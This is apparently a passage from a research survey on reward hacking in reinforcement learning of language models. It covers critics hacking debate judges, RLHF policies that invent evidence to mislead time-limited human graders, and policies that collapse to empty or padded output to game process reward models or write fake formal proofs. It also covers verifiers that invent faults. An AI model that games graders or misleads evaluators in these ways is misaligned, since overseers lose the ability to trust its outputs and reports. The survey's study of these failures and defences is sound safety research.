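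Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B as both solver and critic on the harder problems from MATH, with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge. In their four-turn version, the critic spoke in the second and fourth turns. It learned to agree with the solution at first and then denounce it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. After about 50 updates, the judge's accuracy dropped sharply, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. This also happened, more slowly, with a stronger judge, the same Qwen model as the debaters.

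Yet the solver's accuracy kept rising. With the weaker judge, its final accuracy was between that of a solver trained without a critic and that of one trained on the answer key. The solver could keep improving because the training algorithm compares each solution only with others to the same problem. Suppose the critic leads the judge to accept only 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi's J is then 0.15, small but still positive, so the solver can still learn from the rewards. The critic had made the judge too strict, and Arunkumar and colleagues found that strictness does less damage than leniency for the same number of ranking errors.

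Several differences in design could explain why Kenton and colleagues' judge held up better. Their critic had at most 150 words and no turn after a rebuttal, while each turn in the other study could run to 768 tokens. Their problems also left more room for improvement, whereas the Qwen model in the other study could already solve most of its problems. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this was why the other team limited the model's reasoning. Wells and colleagues caution that the results come from one random seed and that they had put more work into the debate prompts than into the baseline prompts. A run of 100 updates cost them about $250, so repeating it would be affordable.

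It is also unclear whether the critic has to be trained. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, debate with a fixed critic did no better than the solver alone. But in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) found that an unoptimized critic helped in a small test on ten programming questions. Choosing the best of up to 20 answers by the judge's verdict lowered accuracy, and adding a critic's turn removed this effect. Optimizing the critic as well brought no significant further gain.

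### Debate without training

The study by Elasky and colleagues suggests that a critic's text may not help a judge when the critic is no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. They trained no models, and their critic could agree or disagree with the solution without being rewarded for either. They compared debate with consultancy, in which the solver defends its solution and nobody objects. Debate helped in three of their first five model pairings and made no difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right from wrong. Where debate helped, the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected right ones about as often as in consultancy.

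Their later paper, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), added mathematics. The table gives the judge's macro-F1, out of 100, for telling right solutions from wrong ones.

| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 77.3 |
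| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 |
| Code | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 73.9 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 |
| Math | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 |

Elasky and colleagues count debate as successful in five of eight pairings, compared with consultancy, in which the solver defends its own work to the judge. But a judge in ordinary training sees only the solution, and debate clearly improved on that baseline in only four pairings. With GPT-OSS on mathematics, debate beat consultancy only because the solver's defense had misled the judge. With the weakest judge, debate on mathematics was worse than showing the solution alone.

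The judges also tended to follow the critic whether or not it was right. For Qwen3.5-35B on code, recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. This deference does little harm while the critic is honest and usually right, but a critic rewarded in training for every rejection could easily exploit it. A static test of debate can therefore show that a critic can help the judge, but not that the judge will resist a critic that has learned to persuade it.

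### People with a time limit

Human graders can also be weaker than the model they assess, especially when they have little time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes wrong answers more convincing to people. The tasks were answering questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and writing short programs. For the questions, they trained policies with two reward models, one built from people's verdicts on similar answers and the other from general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, a rule meant to imitate hurried graders.

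Next, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students who could program had ten minutes to judge each program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs.

| Task and training reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

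Training barely made the policies more correct, but people approved of their outputs more often. When answering questions, the policies invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the graders wrote. Graders spent slightly more time on these programs than on those written before training, so they had not become careless. When the researchers trained policies on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the wrong outputs misled people far less.

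Later work casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) examined the code and found that the reward models for the question task never received the passage. The policy received only the passage's opening, which in 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to determine the answer. Neither model could learn much about correctness, so training could improve little besides persuasion. In the programming task, the code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

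Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, gave both models the full passage, and switched to a newer policy that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward. When they again withheld the passage from the reward model and shortened it for the policy, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall. They conclude that hacking had already disappeared in that run, but under a broader definition, a reward that rises while accuracy stalls would still count as hacking.

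In a response included in one version of the critique, Wen and colleagues said that popular training software often truncates text and that people with little time can't check a long article either. The human graders in their study did have the passage, which weakens the second point. The critique covers one of the three settings and did not repeat the human tests, so it does not overturn the measured increase in wrong answers that people accepted from these policies. But it does undermine the claim that standard training on human feedback produced the effect, since a policy that can see the passage can earn approval more directly by answering correctly.

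## Graders of solution steps and proofs, fixed and retrained

A grader with an answer key can ignore everything before the final answer, but a grader of proofs has to read the reasoning. A proof's last line is the statement to be proved, and any attempt can end with that line whether or not the argument holds. Zhou's remedy of having the judge solve the problem first doesn't carry over to proofs, because two correct proofs of the same theorem may have hardly a line in common.

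A grader can score each step separately, or it can read the whole proof, list the faults and give one score. The clearest failures come from step scorers that stayed fixed during training. Some of the best results on proofs come from a grader that its developers retrained as the policy improved.

### Why adding up step scores rewards padding

A process reward model is a learned verifier that scores each step of a solution. It usually learns from labels on individual steps, unlike the verifier of Cobbe and colleagues. The trainer must combine the step scores into a reward, and reinforcement learning normally adds up the rewards from each step. The table compares the sum with the lowest step score for four invented responses, where each step is scored from −1 (wrong) to 1 (right).

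| Response | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Wrong | 0.8, 0.7, −0.6 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| Wrong, with five restatements of the problem | The same, plus five scores of 0.9 | 5.4 | −0.6 |
| Five restatements and no solution | Five scores of 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.9 |

When step scores are summed, padding gives the wrong solution a much higher score than the correct one. Taking the minimum instead removes the incentive to pad, because an extra step can never raise the lowest score. The minimum still favors the last response, which contains no mistakes because it doesn't attempt a solution.

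Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained policies under both rules. Their process reward model, built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and trained on PRM800K, did well in static evaluation. It had the best score at the time on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution. To apply the minimum without rewriting the training code, they reweighted the scores:

new score = score × exp(−score ÷ T) ÷ (sum of exp(−score ÷ T) over all steps)

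At their setting of T = 0.1, almost all the weight in the second row of the table falls on the −0.6 score. Every step up to and including the worst one receives roughly that score as credit, and later steps receive almost nothing.

They trained on about 8,000 problems from MATH. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged over five mathematical benchmarks. The scores after training come from the best saved checkpoint, except in the row for the sum.

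| Reward | Average accuracy (%) | Course of training |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.5 | |
| Step scores, sum | About 30 by update 80 | Collapsed at update 25 |
| Step scores, minimum | 49.3 | Hacking at update 270 |
| Answer key | 48.3 | Stable |
| Step scores, minimum, with answer keys for 10% of problems | 53.3 | Stable |

One training response shows how the sum failed. It had three planning steps followed by six solution steps, some of them wrong. The sum made the planning steps more likely and the wrong steps less likely, so the policy learned to plan without solving anything. The minimum made every step less likely, especially the first wrong one, which it reduced the most.

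Taking the minimum of the step scores delayed hacking but did not prevent it. In every run that used step scores alone, the policy eventually output only "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or an empty response. The process reward model scores steps from left to right, without access to what follows, so a harmless opening scores well even when it is the whole response.

Answer keys for a tenth of the problems prevented this, much as occasional use of the exact verifier helped Egashira and colleagues. The apparent gain in accuracy is less certain, because nearly all of it comes from one benchmark, AMC23. The policy trained on both step scores and answer keys solved 82.5% of the problems there, and the policies trained on either alone solved 60%. On the other four benchmarks, the three policies averaged between 45.3% and 46.0%. A further run that mixed answer keys with doubled step rewards collapsed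 at update 365, after the answer checker began accepting long, repetitive responses that ended in the right answer.

### A model that resisted attack and failed in training

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested published process reward models with increasingly strong attacks. They first searched for strings of up to 100 tokens that raised the scores of flawed solutions. The best string raised the average score given by Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter model from 0.31 to 0.92 on problems not used in the search. The attack failed on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which gives each solution the score of its lowest-scoring step.

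They then used each model as the only reward for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME. With the Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write a single sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

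So the policy completely exploited the model that had withstood the direct attack. The attack had to leave the wrong step in place, which kept the minimum score low, but the policy could leave out the mathematics. The collapsed response matches the last row of the invented example and closely resembles one of the near-empty answers that fooled the judges in Zhao and colleagues' study.

To find out what the Skywork model had been rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy had scored 0.246, so 43% of the gain depended on wording. Accuracy stayed so low that the other 57% is not evidence of better mathematics. These runs are a harsh test because a small policy writes very few correct solutions to AIME problems that training could reinforce. Cheng and colleagues' policies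 started from a much better position and improved before they began to hack.

### Step scores as a fallback

One response is to use step scores only when a more reliable verifier provides no signal, as happens in GRPO when every sampled answer is wrong. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) found that an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter policy got every sampled answer wrong on 46% of MATH problems and 83% of problems in a harder set. In its method, a program that checks final answers supplies the reward when the sampled answers to a problem include both right and wrong ones, and the process reward model supplies it only when they are all wrong.

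The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on two of the six benchmarks.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Answer checker only | 71.1 | 39.8 |
| Step scores multiplied into one reward | 31.2 | 14.2 |
| The same, used only when all answers are wrong | 71.0 | 39.6 |
| VeriGate's step credit, used on every question | 67.7 | 34.0 |
| VeriGate | 72.1 | 41.6 |

Restricting the step scores prevented most of the damage. Average gains over the answer checker alone were about 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points for the two policy sizes. The abstract makes the improvement look larger because it reports averages of relative gains, about 20% and 12%.

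VeriGate credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones, although Cheng and colleagues warned against summing. It then subtracts the average of these sums over all steps in the group and divides by their standard deviation. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a habit gives the policy no advantage under this scheme if it shifts or rescales all the sums for a question equally, but padding changes them unequally. Suppose one wrong solution has three steps and another has six, and every step scores 0.8. The average credit is 2.4. The longer solution's first three steps get 4.8, 4.0 and 3.2, while no step of the shorter one gets more than the average. The restriction limits how often the policy can benefit from padding but does not remove the incentive to pad.

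Agrawal and colleagues also scored the trained policies with a second process reward model, Math-Shepherd. It rated VeriGate's responses higher than those of a policy trained on multiplied step scores (0.14 compared with 0.03), so VeriGate had adapted less to the quirks of the grader it was trained on. However, both policies' answers were rarely correct (1.6% and 1.7% of the time).

Trainers can also limit step scores to the early part of a run. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a policy that edits video with software tools. When step scores had a fixed weight in the reward, they rose after update 30 while the reward for the finished result fell. The policy kept gathering evidence, and 44.1% of its attempts hit the length limit, compared with 0.3% when only the result was rewarded. Lowering the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem.

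Proofs have a reliable main verifier only if the policy writes them in a formal language such as Lean, which a program can check. Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, trained models to predict Lean's verdicts and used the predictions only for proofs that Lean had not finished checking after about 90 seconds. After one pass through the training data, a prover trained this way did about as well as one trained on Lean's verdicts alone (62.2% compared with 62.4% on a standard benchmark). The predictor was 87.8% accurate, but its published figures imply that it accepted about 19% of invalid proofs, so it would be risky to use as the only reward.

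Even a formal checker needs careful rules about what it accepts. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports that the share of accepted proofs rose sharply around update 80 because the reward allowed custom commands and helper definitions, which the policy used to write fake proofs. The developers fixed the reward and resumed training from that point.

### A proof grader that invented faults

Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language, where no formal proof checker can overrule the grader. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek-AI built a grader for such proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a language model write and revise proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a mostly sound one with small errors or gaps scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scored 0.

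The grader, which they call the verifier, saw the problem and the proof but no reference solution. It listed any faults and then gave a score, and GRPO rewarded it as follows, provided that it kept to the required format:

verifier's reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

This formula leaves out the list of faults. If the experts gave a proof 0.5 because of a missing case, the verifier could object to a sound step, overlook the missing case, and still get the full reward for answering 0.5. Here the grader itself can exploit its reward. Its false criticisms would matter later, because the prover was to revise its proofs in response to them.

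More recent models also reject proofs for the wrong reasons. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) compared their criticisms with experts' annotations. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of invalid proofs, but only 55.1% when the criticism also had to be correct. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 37.9% of invalid proofs but accepted 96.4% of valid ones.

Shao and colleagues therefore had experts score the verifier's criticisms too, and trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, to predict those scores. It checks whether the alleged faults exist and whether they justify the verdict. The verifier's new reward is the old one multiplied by the meta-verifier's score, so a right verdict based entirely on invented faults gets no reward.

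The meta-verifier's average quality score for the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's agreement with the experts' proof scores stayed the same. But the meta-verifier also supplied part of the reward, so the rise could come from better criticisms or from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier scores highly. A small independent test supports the general idea of checking criticisms. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a grader that checked proofs step by step and confirmed each alleged flaw caught all 10 invalid proofs and approved 8 of 11 valid ones. Simpler graders accepted invalid proofs and invented gaps in valid ones.

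### Rewarding the prover for admitting faults

The policy, or prover, started from the verifier's weights. When Shao and colleagues asked a prover to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to claim success even when the verifier easily found flaws. They made the assessment part of the reward:

prover's reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × assessment score

The verifier supplies the proof score. The assessment score is the product of two factors. The first is 1 minus the difference between the prover's and the verifier's scores for the proof, and the second is the meta-verifier's score for the prover's analysis. The table shows the case where the meta-verifier gives full marks.

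| Verifier's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

When the verifier is right, a prover that admits its proof failed gets 0.24, and one that falsely claims success gets nothing. In the instruction-following runs of He and colleagues, by contrast, self-praise could earn credit. The prover's best strategy is to find and fix the faults before submitting. But if the verifier misses a fatal flaw and scores the proof 1, a prover that reports the flaw gets 0.76, and one that vouches for the proof gets 1.00. The reward trains the prover to agree with the verifier, which amounts to honesty only where the verifier is accurate.

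### Labelling new proofs with more grading

A better prover makes subtler errors, so the verifier needs fresh labelled proofs. Experts at first supplied these with the help of the verifier's criticisms. Shao and colleagues then automated the process:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a fault, also several times, and a majority of its verdicts decides whether the analysis is valid.
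3. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score given, that score becomes the label.
4. If no analysis reports a valid fault, the label is 1. Any other proof goes to an expert or is left out.

Repetition helps because a verifier that usually misses a flaw may still find it occasionally. If each analysis has a 10% chance of finding the flaw, 16 independent analyses have an 81% chance of finding it at least once, and 64 have a 99.9% chance. Confirming an alleged flaw is also easier than discovering one, as in debate. The automated labels replaced human ones entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues write that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments but give no figures.

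### What people checked

The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of six at the 2024 Chinese olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. To get these results, the model wrote 64 proofs per problem, analysed each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Experts then graded the highest-scoring proofs, so the reported scores don't come from the verifier. DeepSeek-AI's experts also graded the model's answers to IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems.

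Other results depend on the verifier's grades alone. The verifier scored the model above GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems written in-house, but only this model had been trained to satisfy earlier versions of that verifier. The verifier also measured the gains from repeated revision.

The expert grades make it very unlikely that the prover had mainly learned to fool its grader, since such a prover would not solve 11 of 12 Putnam problems. But they don't show that retraining the verifier prevented hacking. That would take a comparison run in which the same prover trained against the first verifier, kept fixed, while experts graded samples along the way. Shao and colleagues report no such run, and none without the self-assessment reward. They tested the effect of adding only one component, the meta-verifier, and measured that effect on the verifier, not on the prover's proofs. Fixed graders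 are still used for proofs. *QED-Nano* (2026), for example, trained a small prover with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, chosen partly for speed.

Errors that the prover and verifier share could survive this process. Both start each round from the same weights, and in the final experiments one model did both jobs. If the verifier never detects a certain kind of gap, writing more analyses does not help. The automated procedure then labels the flawed proof 1, which trains the next verifier to accept the argument. Human labels from the early rounds would correct this only if they covered the same kind of gap. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) cites a case of this type, documented by Dang and colleagues, in which repeated revision settled on a wrong proof that both the solver and its grader rated essentially correct.

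*QED* (2026) reports encouraging results from a system that writes and checks proofs for open research problems. With GPT-5.5 as the verifier, the system accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts in the relevant fields agreed with all 17 verdicts. Because only 17 were accepted, the true error rate among accepted proofs could still be as high as about 16%. The proofs also did not come from a policy trained for hundreds of updates to satisfy that verifier.

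### Rewriting the rubric as the policy improves

Retraining the evaluator can also help on tasks that don't involve proofs, where a more direct comparison is available. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), from researchers at Tsinghua University and Tencent, was motivated by the loss of training signal as a policy improves, rather than by hacking. Eventually all the policy's answers meet a rubric's broad criteria and receive equal scores, which leaves GRPO no score differences to learn from.

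In DynamicRubric, a model called the generator reads the policy's current answers to a question and writes weighted yes-or-no criteria that separate them. Another model, which stays frozen, applies the criteria. For each criterion, the generator earns

*v* × (1 − *v*)

where *v* is the share of answers that meet it, and the total is an average weighted by importance. A criterion that half the answers meet earns 0.25, and one that all of them meet earns nothing.

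This reward has a loophole because it stays the same if every yes becomes a no. The criterion "contains a factual error" would earn as much as "contains no factual error", even though it favors the worse answers. The generator therefore gets a second reward when its criteria correctly order other answers to the same question whose ranking is already known. These ranked answers serve the same purpose as the expert scores did for the proof verifier. Removing this second reward lowered the generator's average accuracy on preference tests from 58.1% to 56.9%, and removing the first lowered it to 52.7%.

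The researchers trained Qwen3-8B policies and compared their answers using another language model. On AlpacaEval, the policy scored 67.1 with DynamicRubric, compared with 58.5 when a 235-billion-parameter model wrote the rubrics without seeing the answers. They then continued training the improved policy in two separate runs, one with the old rubric generator and one with a generator retrained on the improved policy's answers. The retrained generator led to larger gains on all four writing benchmarks. *DeepSeekMath-V2* lacks this kind of comparison, though this one covers only one further round of training and doesn't test for hacking.

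Tencent now uses a model trained this way in WeChat's search service. Searches and time spent rose significantly in a live test, though the company gives no figures, and neither measure shows whether the answers were correct. The frozen model is the more likely weak point. Retraining changes the questions this model answers but doesn't correct its mistakes, so a policy could still earn undeserved reward if the frozen model credits content that an answer only implies, as the judges of Mahmoud and colleagues did.

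*RARE* (2026) isolates the effect of a single rubric revision on a policy being trained to write video scripts. In each comparison, two runs started from the same checkpoint and used the same data in the same order, but one kept the original rubric and the other switched to a revised one. The revised rubric led to better scripts in all three styles tested. Each comparison lasted only 20 training updates, fewer than most exploits in earlier experiments took to appear.
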